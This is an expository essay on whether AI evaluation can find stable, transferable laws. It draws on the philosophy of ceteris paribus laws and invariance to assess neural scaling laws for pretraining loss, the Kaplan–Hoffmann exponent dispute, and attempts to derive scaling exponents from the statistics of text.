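# Whether AI evaluation can find stable, transferable laws

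## What would count as a law in AI evaluation

*Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 125 papers, defines AI evaluation as measuring and anticipating the behaviour of AI systems and their effects on society, to inform decisions about their use. Anticipating behaviour requires regularities, and researchers have reported several. A language model's error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve as developers scale the model up. A few underlying factors predict scores on many different tests. The length of task that the best models can complete has doubled at a fairly steady rate. Some of these regularities are called laws, while others are trends that people extend into the future.

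An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers train a model by running it on data and adjusting the parameters to reduce its errors. Compute is the amount of calculation this takes. Language models begin with pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it did not train on, as average surprise per token, so lower is better. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's performance, often this loss, to its number of parameters, amount of training data or compute.

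A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which evaluators use to compare models. They run it with a harness, the software that gives the model its prompts, tools and memory during the test and limits its time or cost. A capability is what a system would reliably do under suitable conditions. Evaluators can't observe capabilities directly, so the textbook *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo) treats evaluation as inferring a system's hidden properties from its observed responses, which continues after someone has collected a dataset and computed a score.

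Suppose a forecaster plots thirty current models' scores on a programming benchmark against the compute that went into each model, and the scores lie close to a rising curve. She wants to predict how a model with ten times the compute will perform, how a model from a laboratory outside her data will perform, and how models will do on programming work unlike the benchmark. She can't tell from the curve alone whether it will hold in these cases. That depends on what sort of regularity it is, a question philosophers of science have debated for decades, mostly about biology and economics.

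### Why exceptionless laws are the wrong standard

Mitchell (2000), in *Dimensions of Scientific Law*, lists four conditions that the traditional conception sets for a law of nature: it must have empirical content, hold at all times and places, have no exceptions, and hold by natural necessity rather than by accident. Mendel's law of segregation states that half of an organism's reproductive cells carry one member of a pair of gene variants and half carry the other. It does not qualify, since it has exceptions and holds only because evolution happened to produce organisms whose genes behave this way. The traditional view therefore classes it as a non-law, along with the philosophers' stock example of an accidental truth, that all the coins in somebody's pocket are copper.

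No regularity about AI models could meet this standard, because the models are manufactured and their makers keep changing how they make them. But the standard doesn't help a forecaster distinguish a curve that will hold for five more years from one that will break next month, since both fail it.

Mitchell argues that scientists use laws that fall far short of the traditional standard. Physicists once thought the conservation of matter was universal, then learned that matter converts into energy at high enough energies. Scientists still use the older law every day. "Exceptionlessness is not required for a law to be useful", she writes, as long as its users have some understanding of where it applies.

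### Other things being equal

The generalization that a model with more training compute scores higher is false as stated, because some models with more compute score worse than models with less. The obvious fix is to add "other things being equal", which makes it what philosophers call a ceteris paribus law. But the qualified statement risks being empty, because any exception could be dismissed as a case where other things weren't equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) describes this dilemma.

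In *Ceteris Paribus Lost*, Earman, Roberts and Smith (2002) argue that laws qualified by "other things being equal" are empty, mainly because nobody can test them. Even if a case meets the law's condition, we cannot infer that the predicted result will follow, or even that it will follow with some probability, because other things may not be equal and the law gives no estimate of how often they are not. If someone can spell out what "equal" requires, the qualifier only abbreviates an explicit condition that could replace it. Otherwise, the prediction rests on an assumption that cannot be tested.

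Explaining each exception after the fact does not support a proposed law. Earman and colleagues give the example of a supposed law that white substances are safe for human consumption, other things being equal. Every poisonous white substance has a chemical explanation for being poisonous, backed by independent evidence, but none of those explanations supports the law. The same applies to a curve of AI scores. When a large model scores worse than the curve predicts, there is usually a real reason, such as poor data, a fault in the harness or a badly chosen learning rate, but the curve may be worthless even if that reason is correct.

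They would replace the qualified law with a precise claim about a stated population, together with whatever is known about the exceptions. On their view, an oncologist who says that smoking causes cancer, other things being equal, is pointing to a body of testable facts: smokers get lung cancer at a higher rate than non-smokers, and certain compounds in smoke turn cells cancerous at a higher rate than normal. The forecaster would likewise state which laboratories and release dates her models come from, the slope of the curve and the scatter around it.

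Lange (2002), in *Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?*, thinks the worry about "other things being equal" qualifiers is overdone. A qualifier has a definite meaning when the people who use it share an understanding of what counts as a disturbance, and can argue that a factor counts as one without first checking whether the prediction came true. Chemists knew that compounds combine elements in fixed proportions by mass, except for substances such as ruby (where chromium atoms replace aluminium atoms at random) and long-chain molecules of variable length. They could then use DNA's structure to argue that it was another exception. Lange contrasts this with the meaningless qualifier of a runner who claims he can run a four-minute mile, other things being equal, then fails on a dry track in good health and blames the race being held on the third Sunday in March.

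Both positions lead forecasters to much the same practice of stating beforehand what would excuse a failed prediction. Lange's version is harder for the field to satisfy, because it relies on a shared sense of what disturbs the relation, and evaluators have had far less time than chemists to develop one. The stricter version has a different drawback, since even a precise claim about thirty named models does not extend to any other model.

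### Which changes a relation survives

Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, examines the changes under which a generalisation would continue to hold, rather than whether it counts as a law. A generalisation that holds under some range of changes is invariant, and that range is its domain of invariance. A generalisation can be invariant within a limited domain and fail outside it.

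A generalization can easily stay true under some changes. Woodward's example is the statement that all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on 8 January 1999 were dimes, which would have stayed true whatever the position of Mars. The more informative changes are what he calls interventions. An intervention changes one variable so that any effect on a second variable comes only through the first, with no other cause of the second changing alongside it. A falling barometer reading goes with storms because air pressure affects both. If somebody nails the needle at positions picked by a random number generator, the readings no longer correlate with the weather. By contrast, heating a gas in a rigid container raises its pressure as the gas law predicts.

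The forecaster's curve may partly reflect differences between models other than compute. Models with more compute also tend to be newer, and their makers may have had better data and more practice. If a laboratory changed only the compute, the score might move less than the curve suggests. A series of models that differ only in size and compute comes much closer to showing the effect of such a change. Trends over calendar time are further from showing a cause, because a finished model does not become more capable as time passes. A trend over time can still be used for forecasting, as a barometer is used to forecast storms, while time remains linked to whatever improves the models, but that link can break without any warning in the past scores.

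Woodward also allows degrees of invariance, and borrows an example from the econometrician Trygve Haavelmo. Someone who tests a car on a flat, dry road can establish a very accurate relation between the pressure on the throttle and the car's top speed, good enough for driving the car at a chosen speed. That relation no longer holds on a hill, in a headwind or after the spark plugs are cleaned, but the engineering principles behind the engine still do.

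Gases give a case with formulas. The ideal gas law is PV = nRT, where P is pressure, V volume, n the amount of gas, T temperature and R a constant. It breaks down where the attraction between molecules and their own volume begin to matter. The van der Waals equation, written for one unit (a mole) of gas, corrects for both:

(P + a/V²)(V − b) = RT

The constants a and b differ from gas to gas. This equation holds wherever the ideal law does and in some conditions where the ideal law fails, so its domain of invariance is larger. For many pairs of relations, neither domain contains the other. Woodward argues that the comparison then depends on which changes matter most in the subject, and that researchers learn this from what has proved invariant there before. Researchers in AI evaluation have only a short record of such results to learn from.

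### Stability and strength

Mitchell replaces the line between laws and accidents with a continuum. She places conservation of mass-energy near one end and the coins in the pocket at the other, with most of science in between. Every law about the world depends on conditions that could have been different. Galileo's law of free fall, with its particular rate of acceleration, depends on the mass of the Earth, and Mendel's law depends on an episode in evolution. The Earth's mass is the more durable condition, and Mitchell calls this durability stability. Laws also differ in strength, which is separate from stability. Given the conditions, the fall of a body is fixed, while the gene a particular cell receives is a matter of probability.

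A plot of scores shows how strong a relationship is, by how tightly the points fit the curve, but not how stable it is. The forecaster's thirty models might lie almost exactly on a line because they were trained by similar methods, and the line could disappear once those methods are no longer used. Mitchell discusses a biological version of this worry, from the philosopher John Beatty, that evolution may remove the conditions that make a generalisation true. The psychologist Lee Cronbach warned in 1975 that generalisations about people decay, and language models change much faster than species or societies.

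### The arrangement behind a regularity

Pemberton and Cartwright (2014), in *Ceteris paribus laws need machines to generate them*, argue that most of the regularities scientists record as laws come from what Cartwright calls a nomological machine. This is a sufficiently stable arrangement whose parts and properties, acting together repeatedly, give rise to regular behaviour. The Sun and a planet form one, and it produces the planet's elliptical orbit. A toaster is another. Pressing its lever produces toast, but not if the toaster is broken, and pressing the lever of a different machine, such as a toilet cistern, does not produce toast. According to Mitchell's summary of Cartwright's earlier work, scientists in the laboratory construct such arrangements with great effort and shield them from outside influences.

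A scaling study fits this description well. The experimenters keep one model design and one mixture of data, choose a suitable learning rate for each size, and measure loss on the same held-out text. The smooth curve appears only under these conditions. The machine behind a benchmark score consists of the model, the harness, the tasks and the scorer.

Pemberton and Cartwright see two ways to respond when something disturbs the machine. An astronomer can add the other planets to the description of an orbit, which makes predictions more accurate but also makes the model more complicated and may mean it fits fewer cases. Or she can keep the simple ellipse and state that it applies only where other bodies have little effect. Adding a correction for each laboratory to a formula for AI scores involves the same trade-off.

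Knowing the mechanism behind a regularity also shows which changes matter. The Romans knew that malaria was more common near swamps and blamed foul air. They were right about the pattern, but effective control became possible only once people had identified the bite of an infected mosquito as the cause, which explains why spraying a swamp works if the spray kills mosquitoes.

Earman and colleagues also dispute Cartwright's view that laws describe the capacities of things and not regularities in how they behave. They reply that experimenters who know enough background regularities can already work out which factors to control. The practical advice does not depend on who is right. Pemberton and Cartwright claim only that a working machine is generally a necessary condition for such a law to be true, and do not say what conditions would be sufficient.

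### Reliable enough for a purpose

On Lange's view, a law goes with a rule of inference that leads to conclusions close enough to the truth for the use people intend. Lange uses the example of Boyle's law, that the pressure and volume of a gas vary inversely. The scientists who discovered it knew the disturbances that mattered for their purposes, but they did not know about the forces between molecules or the other small influences that make real gases depart from it.

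Reliability is only half of it, since an accident can be reliable too. Lange adds that the laws of a science must form a set that stays reliable under every supposition that is of interest to that science and consistent with the set. His main example comes from the study of species on islands, where ecologists have proposed

S = cA^z

Here S is the number of species an island settles at, A is its area, and c and z are constants specific to the group of species and the group of islands. This is a power law, like the scaling law for pretraining loss. To count as a law of the field, it should still hold if Montserrat had been half as large, but it need not hold if the Earth had lacked a magnetic field, because people who study islands are not concerned with that possibility. Lange does not insist that the area law meets this standard, since so many influences may matter that only a case-by-case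 approach will work.

This latitude helps an AI forecaster less than it helps an ecologist, who can set aside creatures that navigate like aeroplanes. The forecaster is asking about new training methods, new laboratories and new kinds of task, so she cannot exclude them. A much more local relation would be enough if she had a narrower purpose, such as choosing the size of the next model in a series that one laboratory is already developing.

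### Four tests

Together, these accounts suggest four questions to ask about any regularity in AI evaluation. A lawlike regularity here is a pattern that holds under a stated range of changes and supports predictions about cases not yet observed.

1. Does the relation fit the data it came from, and how large are the errors?
2. Does it extrapolate, that is, predict correctly beyond the range of those data?
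3. Does it transfer to other models, tasks or laboratories?
4. Does it survive other reasonable choices by the evaluator about what to test, how to run and score the test, and which formula to fit?

Fit is the easiest test to pass, since even "All the coins are dimes" fits its data perfectly. Several formulas may also fit the same points about equally well but give different predictions beyond them. Testing extrapolation therefore requires setting both the prediction and the amount of error that would count as failure before the new result is known. In the gas example, measurements at low pressure would not have shown where Boyle's law fails.

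A law can transfer partially. The form of the equation in the species-area law is meant to hold for both beetles in the Antilles and birds in Indonesia, but the constants c and z have to be estimated separately for each. A relation between compute and score might transfer in the same way. That would be a real finding about AI systems, but predicting the score of a new laboratory's first model would still require some results from that laboratory to set the constants.

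Moving to a new laboratory, as in the third question, changes what is being studied, while a new harness or scoring rule, as in the fourth, changes how it is measured. Either can change the same score, so results from two laboratories that each used their own harness are hard to compare.

### Where the evaluator's aims come in

An evaluator's aims first affect the choice of what to measure. In their survey, Burden and colleagues distinguish three motives for evaluation: comparing systems, understanding why they behave as they do, and gaining assurance that they are safe or reliable. Developers and regulators deciding whether a system is safe to release need different tasks from a company considering whether it could automate some of its work, though both use the term "capability evaluations". Burden and colleagues also note that benchmark results depend on the particular mixture of test items.

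Aims also shape how evaluators run the test, score it and fit a curve to the results. Evaluators comparing products will often want the average over many tasks, while those looking for danger may want the worst behaviour a determined tester can provoke. Burden and colleagues describe another option, reporting performance as a function of a task feature such as difficulty.

A result that depends on such choices need not be arbitrary. Water boils at about 100 °C at sea level and about 93 °C at 2,000 metres, but boiling point varies with pressure in a regular way that a table can record. Similarly, a model might solve 40 per cent of a set of programming tasks with a ten-minute limit and 60 per cent with a two-hour limit. Neither number is the true score, but if the evaluator reports the limit, and scores rise with it in a similar way for other models, that relationship can be used to make predictions.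 The dependence becomes a problem when evaluators don't report the choice, or when each reasonable choice ranks the models differently and no one can explain why.

Aims can also change the systems. Once a score affects sales, investment or regulation, developers have a reason to train towards it. Truong and Koyejo connect this with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target, and argue that the pressure grows as a benchmark's audience widens. According to Burden and colleagues, this happens when test questions get into training data and when developers who test repeatedly on one benchmark tune their systems to it at the expense of broader tasks. Water's boiling point, by contrast, does not change when it is published in a table. An evaluator can partly check for these problems by writing new tasks of the same kind and difficulty, keeping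 them private, and seeing whether the models do as well on those.

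## The power law for pretraining loss

A developer who plans to train a language model with ten times the usual compute can rarely afford to train several versions and keep the best. Developers instead train a series of small models, fit a formula to their pretraining losses, and use it to choose the size of the large model and predict its loss. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, popularised the most widely used formula:

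L = e + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The irreducible loss, e, would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from finite data. Researchers estimate all five constants (e, A, B, a and b) from the losses of trained models.

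In a power law, multiplying the input by a given factor has the same proportional effect at any scale. If a is 0.3, doubling the number of parameters N cuts the term A/N^a by 19 per cent, whether the model grows from 10 million parameters to 20 million or from 10 billion to 20 billion.

### How loss falls with compute

Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the compute C is about 6ND. With a fixed budget, a larger model has to train on less text. To find the best split, substitute D = C/6N into the formula and set the derivative with respect to N to zero, which gives

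aA/N^a = bB/D^b

At this point a slightly larger model would gain exactly as much as it lost from having slightly less data. Combining the condition with C = 6ND gives the best model size and the best amount of data:

N ∝ C^(b/(a+b)) and D ∝ C^(a/(a+b))

Putting these back into the formula makes both reducible terms shrink at the same rate, so

L − e ∝ C^(−ab/(a+b))

For example, if a and b are both 0.3, the exponent is 0.09/0.6, or 0.15. Ten times the compute then leaves 10^(−0.15), or about 71 per cent, of the reducible loss, and 10,000 times the compute leaves about 25 per cent.

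Suppose a developer fits an exponent of 0.15 when the true value is 0.13. After a tenfold increase in compute, 74 per cent of the reducible loss remains instead of the 71 per cent she predicted, and she might not notice the difference. After a 10,000-fold increase, 30 per cent remains instead of 25, so the reducible loss is a fifth higher than she predicted. Halving the reducible loss takes about 200 times the compute, while her fit predicts about 100 times.

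The estimate of e matters too. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) found that leaving out e can make an exponent look less than half its real size. If the loss is 2.5, of which 1.5 is irreducible, and the exponent is 0.15, ten times the compute lowers the loss to 2.21. Fitting a power law without e to those two points gives an exponent of about 0.054 and a predicted loss of 1.52 at 10,000 times the original compute, compared with 1.75 from the formula with e.

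The general shape of the curve looks fairly secure. When Barkeshli and colleagues held model size fixed and varied the data, a power law with a constant term had a squared error 50 to 100 times smaller than the best exponential curve. But the two-variable formula above often fitted their losses much worse than a small neural network did.

### Kaplan against Hoffmann

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues concluded in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that developers should spend most of a larger compute budget on a larger model. They found that the best model size grew as compute to the power 0.88, or 0.73 after a correction for how they trained small models. Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent at 0.5, which means that the model and the training data should grow by the same factor. For a developer with 10,000 times the compute, Kaplan's corrected exponent implies a model about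 830 times as large trained on about 12 times as much text, while Hoffmann's implies 100 times as much of both.

Kaplan's result influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. Hoffmann and colleagues then followed their own advice to train a model called Chinchilla, which outperformed larger models trained with a similar amount of compute. This showed that their advice was better, but it didn't explain why the two groups had measured such different exponents.

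Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's result and then corrected the method step by step. They trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, on two collections of web text. The table gives the exponent for the best model size after each correction.

| Training set-up | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Exponent on RefinedWeb | Model growth for 10 times the compute (RefinedWeb) |
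|---|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.864 | 0.835 | 6.8 times |
| Counting the last layer's compute | 0.699 | 0.706 | 5.1 times |
| Also shortening the warm-up | 0.603 | 0.602 | 4.0 times |
| Also matching learning-rate decay to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 | 3.7 times |
| Tuning the optimizer for each size, without decay | 0.518 | 0.497 | 3.1 times |

Kaplan and colleagues left out the compute a model uses in its last layer, where it produces a score for every possible next token. This omission understates total compute by roughly 10 per cent for the larger models and 90 per cent for the smallest.

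During warm-up, at the start of training, the learning rate (how far each step adjusts the parameters) rises from a low value. Kaplan's warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, which was longer than the ideal training run for some small models. Every model also processed about half a million tokens between parameter adjustments, so the small ones made only a few hundred adjustments.

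Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected a different cause, the learning rate schedule. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually after warm-up, and Kaplan's group had not matched this decay to the length of each run. Porian and colleagues found that matching the decay to run length moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and they reached 0.5 without any decay.

Every version in the table fitted its own data very closely. R², the share of the variation that a fit accounts for, was 0.998 and 0.999 on the two datasets for the set-up close to Kaplan's, and 0.998 and 0.997 after the final tuning. The first exponent was wrong despite the close fit, because the faults grew steadily worse as the models got smaller, which changed the slope of the line without scattering the points around it.

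In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), Pearce and Song attributed the corrected figure of 0.73 to parameter counting and model size alone. Kaplan's group had not counted the embeddings, the parameters that store a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Embeddings make up much of a small model, but their share falls to a small fraction as models grow. Pearce and Song used Hoffmann's formula to simulate training curves for 20 models across Kaplan's range of sizes, then fitted a power law using Kaplan's way of counting, which gave an exponent close to 0.73.

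If M is the number of parameters outside the embeddings, their model gives the total as N = M + wM^(1/3), where w is a constant. In the smallest models the embeddings dominate, so N grows only as the cube root of M. The best M then grows as compute to the power b/(a/3 + b), where compute also excludes the embeddings. If a = b = 0.3, this exponent is 0.75 for the smallest models and 0.5 for very large ones, where embeddings hardly matter. A straight line fitted over Kaplan's range therefore gives an exponent that applies only in that range.

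### How fits vary with the investigator

Most published scaling laws have not been scrutinized this way, and many cannot be, because the papers omit necessary details. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers, 45 of which gave a quantified scaling law. Only 28 described how they fitted the curve, and 19 supplied their analysis code. Most trained no model above a billion parameters, and most reported no meaningful check of the law they proposed.

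Li and colleagues also refitted the formula, varying one choice at a time. They used the runs of Porian and colleagues, their own models of 12 million to a billion parameters, and 245 results that other researchers had recovered from a figure in Hoffmann's paper. When they dropped the largest of their own models, the recommended balance of data and parameters shifted a great deal.

An investigator's expectations can also affect the result through her choice of which models to train. A common rule of thumb from Hoffmann's work is to train on 20 tokens per parameter. When Li and colleagues fitted the formula using only models with at most 18 tokens per parameter, it put the best ratio for large budgets below 18. When they used only models with at least 22, it put the best ratio above 22. Someone who trains only models near the ratio she believes in is therefore likely to confirm it.

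Even with the same data, the fitted constants can depend on where the fitting program starts its search. On the data recovered from Hoffmann's figure, a search that began at Hoffmann's published constants ended almost exactly where it started. Searching from 4,500 different starting points found constants that fit the data better.

When every model was trained at the same learning rate, the fitted law varied greatly with the rate chosen. Surprisingly, pooling the runs at all learning rates, good and bad, gave nearly the same law as keeping only the best run at each model size. Perhaps the poor learning rates raised the loss by a similar proportion at every size, which would move the curve up without changing its slope much.

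The choice of formula also matters. Hoffmann's version adds the effects of model size and data, whereas Kaplan's lets them interact. *Skaling* (2026) compares the additive formula with one that combines Hoffmann's exponents with an interaction like Kaplan's. Both fit one full set of training runs almost equally well, with R² values of 0.995 and 0.998. But for models larger than those used in the fit, the additive formula's error in predicting loss was about three times as large (1.48 against 0.47). In the most distant extrapolation, the two formulas had similarly large errors, 2.46 and 2.32.

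### Hundreds of runs on small models

This record has led many researchers to conclude that scaling laws from small models are unreliable. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* that the laws hold for small models too, and that researchers have missed them by tuning hyperparameters too little. Hyperparameters are the training settings a developer chooses, such as the learning rate and batch size.

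They fitted Hoffmann's formula to models of about 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters. They used models of 67 and 134 million to decide on the method, and reserved models of 268 million for the final test. At each size they trained models with randomly chosen combinations of seven hyperparameters and kept the lowest loss for each amount of data. They tried more than 800 combinations at each of the four smallest sizes, 128 at each of the middle two and 64 at the largest.

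To see how much tuning mattered, they repeated the fit with fewer combinations per size. With 4 combinations, no law was visible, and with 16 the results were still too noisy to estimate one. With 64 the law was clear but extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only with 256. Their best law, from the full search, had a mean squared error of 0.00002 at 268 million parameters, or a typical error of about 0.0045 bits per character. The test models were eight times as large as the largest in the fit and took about 64 times the compute.

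Small models need more trials because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of random combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. Four random tries would therefore have about a 28 per cent chance of including one that good at the smaller size, and about a 73 per cent chance at the larger. Trying four combinations at every size puts small models at a disadvantage, because they will usually end up further from their best loss than larger models will.

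Lourie and colleagues measure the difficulty of tuning by the effective number of hyperparameters, which is the number of independent directions in the space of settings that affect the loss. This number fell to about one as models grew. If random differences between runs are negligible, the gap between the best run found and the best possible shrinks as M^(−2/g), where M is the number of runs and g is the effective number of hyperparameters. Reaching the same gap as 100 runs with g = 2 takes about 14 runs with g = 1 and about 860 with g = 3.

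The search takes little compute because the models are tiny. If training data grows in proportion to parameters, training one model with a billion parameters takes as much compute as training 1,024 models with 34 million, or 65,536 with 4 million.

### A disagreement about counting

Contrary to the earlier diagnosis, Lourie and colleagues conclude that the way parameters are counted matters little compared with tuning. They tried six ways of counting, with and without embeddings, the last layer and the extra compute for attention (the part of the model that relates tokens to one another), and each gave a reasonable law. But Pearce and Song attribute the gap between the exponents 0.73 and 0.5 to the way of counting, applied to small models, and Barkeshli and colleagues reproduced the discrepancy in their own experiments by including or excluding embeddings. In Porian's experiments, counting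 the last layer's compute changed the exponent more than any other single correction.

These findings are compatible because they concern different uses of the law. Lourie and colleagues asked whether a fitted law predicts the loss of a larger model, whereas the Kaplan dispute was about how to divide a budget between parameters and data. A different count can leave the predicted loss almost unchanged but change the recommended model size a good deal, so the count still matters to a developer choosing a model size. The same distinction explains why learning-rate decay barely changed Porian's exponent but reduced Lourie's squared error on the test models by 98 per cent.

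### How far the small models can predict

Developers train models with hundreds of billions of parameters, so a prediction for 268 million is modest. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to separate samples of runs, the curves agreed well near the data but spread apart farther from it, mainly because the estimates of e varied widely. At 34 million parameters the loss is still falling fast, so the data contain little information about where it will level off.

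They also work out how an error at one size affects a forecast, in the simplified case where e is known and the law is a straight line on logarithmic axes. With four equally spaced sizes and a forecast one step beyond them, an error at the largest size shifts the forecast by the same amount, while an error at the smallest shifts it by half as much in the opposite direction. The shift grows as the forecast moves further from the data. By the same formula, at about 34 billion parameters, ten doublings beyond their data, an error at the smallest size shifts the forecast by about 3.2 times the error, still in the opposite direction. If poor tuning made the reducible loss of the 4-million-parameter model 5 per cent too high, the reducible loss forecast for the 34-billion-parameter model would be about 14 per cent too low.

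Lourie and colleagues compared two model designs, which differ in whether the layers that rescale the model's internal numbers come before each block of computation (pre-norm) or after it (post-norm). Pre-norm did better at every size they tested. Post-norm appeared to overtake it at larger scales when they fitted a separate e for each design, but not when they fitted a shared e. The forecast for large models therefore depended on an assumption about e that they couldn't test with the small models. They favour pre-norm, partly because it was easier to tune and scaled better near the sizes they tested.

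### Whether tuning creates the law or reveals it

One could read all this as evidence that investigators manufacture the law. They run hundreds of models, keep only the best at each size, and find that these lie on a curve. Lourie and colleagues also dropped the two shortest training lengths from the fit because this improved their predictions at the middle sizes. Porian and colleagues knew which exponent they hoped to reach and could have stopped making corrections when they reached it.

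But selecting the best run at four sizes does not by itself make those results predict the best run at a size eight times larger. Lourie's group did not use the 268-million-parameter models to fit the curve or choose the method, and the prediction for those models was still accurate. Porian's group chose the final settings for low loss, without considering the exponent. They tuned on only one dataset, and the exponent came out near 0.5 on the other as well. If the law were a product of the search, it would be hard to explain why separate searches gave similar curves near the data.

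Tuning is better read as removing interference, much as an experimenter shields a nomological machine from outside influences. Barkeshli and colleagues include tuning in their definition of the loss, L(N, D), which is the minimum over all the hyperparameter settings tried. On this reading, the law describes the best-tuned models, and an investigator who tunes too little will miss it even though it holds.

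On this reading, anyone can blame a failed prediction on poor tuning, which is the excuse Earman and colleagues objected to. Lourie and colleagues partly meet the objection with a test of tuning that does not use the scaling law. Close to the best settings, loss rises roughly as a quadratic function of the distance from them, with random noise added. The lowest losses in a random search should therefore follow a particular statistical distribution, and if they don't, the search has probably missed the best settings. Researchers can run this check at a single model size, before they know whether the law's prediction succeeded, so it provides the kind of independent evidence Lange asks for.

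The post-norm models passed the check, though over a narrower range of losses, and their scaling law still predicted less well than the pre-norm one. Lourie and colleagues suggest that further tuning would improve the law's predictions. That may be true, but their check had already indicated that the search had found the best settings, so their explanation needs evidence from a further search.

The law gives forecasters the loss that a developer can reach with a given design and thorough tuning, but a particular laboratory's model may do worse. Sensitivity to hyperparameters falls as models grow, so a large model should come close to its best loss with less tuning. Lourie's group also relied on this decline in its test, where it tried only 64 hyperparameter combinations at 268 million parameters. Its evidence for the decline comes from models up to that size, all of one general type and trained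 on the same collection of educational web pages.

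## Whether the loss law can be derived and carried to new data

Lourie's group trained its models on educational web pages, so the law's close fit doesn't show whether it would hold for a hospital's medical notes. If researchers could derive the law from measurable features of the text and the network, they would know which conditions it depends on and could estimate how new data would change it before paying for the training runs.

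Researchers disagree about whether the exponents a and b, which matter most in a long forecast, come from the data, the network or both.

### Explanations that start from the data

*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) reviews two explanations of the loss law. In the first, real data occupy a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of possible inputs, and a network approximates a smooth function on that surface by dividing the surface into small regions. Halving the width of the regions on a d-dimensional surface requires 2^d times as many, so the law's exponent is inversely proportional to d.

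The second explanation, a conjecture by Michaud and colleagues, is that prediction consists of separate subtasks, or quanta, which a model learns in order of how often they are useful. If learning the k-th subtask lowers the loss by an amount proportional to k^−(α+1), the reducible loss left after n subtasks is roughly proportional to n^−α. With α = 1, learning ten times as many subtasks cuts the reducible loss to about a tenth.

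Both explanations assume the structure in the data that produces the power law. Brill tries to derive that structure from percolation theory, the mathematics of how randomly filled sites on a grid join into clusters. In Brill's model, data points that require the same behaviour form a cluster. At a critical density of filled sites, the cluster sizes follow a power law, as the second explanation requires. Above that density, one cluster dominates, as in the first explanation. Brill tested this only on simulated toy data, so the tests don't show whether language has either structure.

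### Predicting an exponent from two statistics of text

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, measured the relevant structure in real text. They assume a model large enough and trained long enough that only the amount of data limits it, so their derivation concerns b, the data exponent.

A token far back in a text helps to predict the next one only if the training data are plentiful enough to reveal the connection. The correlation between tokens n places apart weakens with distance as n^−β. Estimating it from D tokens leaves a sampling error of about D^(−1/2), so a model can learn to use tokens only up to the distance n* at which the correlation sinks to the size of that error:

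n* ∝ D^(1/(2β))

The other statistic is the next-token entropy, the average surprise that would remain for an ideal predictor who saw the previous n tokens. It falls towards its floor as n^−γ. If the model makes good use of everything within reach, its loss is close to the entropy at n*, which gives

L − e ∝ D^(−γ/(2β)), or b = γ/(2β)

More data therefore helps mainly by letting the model use context from further back in the text. Cagnetta and colleagues measured both statistics on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

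| Text | β | γ | Predicted b | Reducible loss left after 10 times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 65 per cent |
| WikiText | 0.94 ± 0.16 | 0.265 ± 0.016 | 0.141 ± 0.025 | 72 per cent |

They then trained GPT-2-style transformers (the network design behind most language models) from scratch on both collections, and LLaMA-style ones on TinyStories. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the measured exponents overlapped the predicted range in fits to as many as 10 of the first 12 points on TinyStories, and to all 8 on WikiText.

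A harder test compared loss curves for predictions from n previous tokens, with n = 1, 2, 3 and more. These curves look very different, but the theory implies that they should fall on a single curve once the amount of data is divided by n^(2β) and the loss is multiplied by n^γ. They roughly did, with no adjustable constants. The LLaMA-style model was a partial exception, since its curves lined up better with a β of 0.6 to 0.7 than with the measured 0.88.

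Cagnetta and colleagues expect the derivation to fail for shallow networks and simple word-counting models, which learn too slowly to use all the context within reach. The derivation also suggests that the exponent might change with more data. In WikiText, the correlations decay at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens, so the loss curve should bend once there is enough data for a model to use context further back than that. The experiments reached only a few tens of tokens of useful context, whereas current models train on trillions of tokens and can take in more than 100,000 at once.

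A developer with a new kind of text would also have to train one good model on it before using the method. There are too many possible contexts to measure the entropy by counting, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of their best-trained models. Models of quite different designs gave consistent values, which supports treating γ as a property of the text.

### A power law from random walks

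Barkeshli and colleagues removed the power laws from the data. They built a random graph of 8,192 nodes and about 53,000 links, with every pair of nodes equally likely to be linked, and generated sequences by following random links from node to node. Most nodes had close to 13 links, and correlations along the walk decayed exponentially. The loss of two-layer transformers trained to predict the next node still followed power laws, with average exponents of 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data.

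As the amount of data varied, the power law's average squared error was 24 times smaller than that of the best exponential curve, a less decisive result than on web text, where it was 53 times smaller. Using graphs whose link counts do follow a power law made little difference to the results.

Sampling error can explain a power law in the amount of data, D, here. A program that only counted how often each node follows each other node would have an excess loss proportional to 1/D. Cagnetta's mechanism cannot be at work, because only the current node affects the next step, so looking further back doesn't improve the prediction. The experiment doesn't refute the derivation for text, but it does refute the general claim that a power law in the loss must come from a power law in the data. A researcher who sees a power law therefore can't tell from its shape what produced it.

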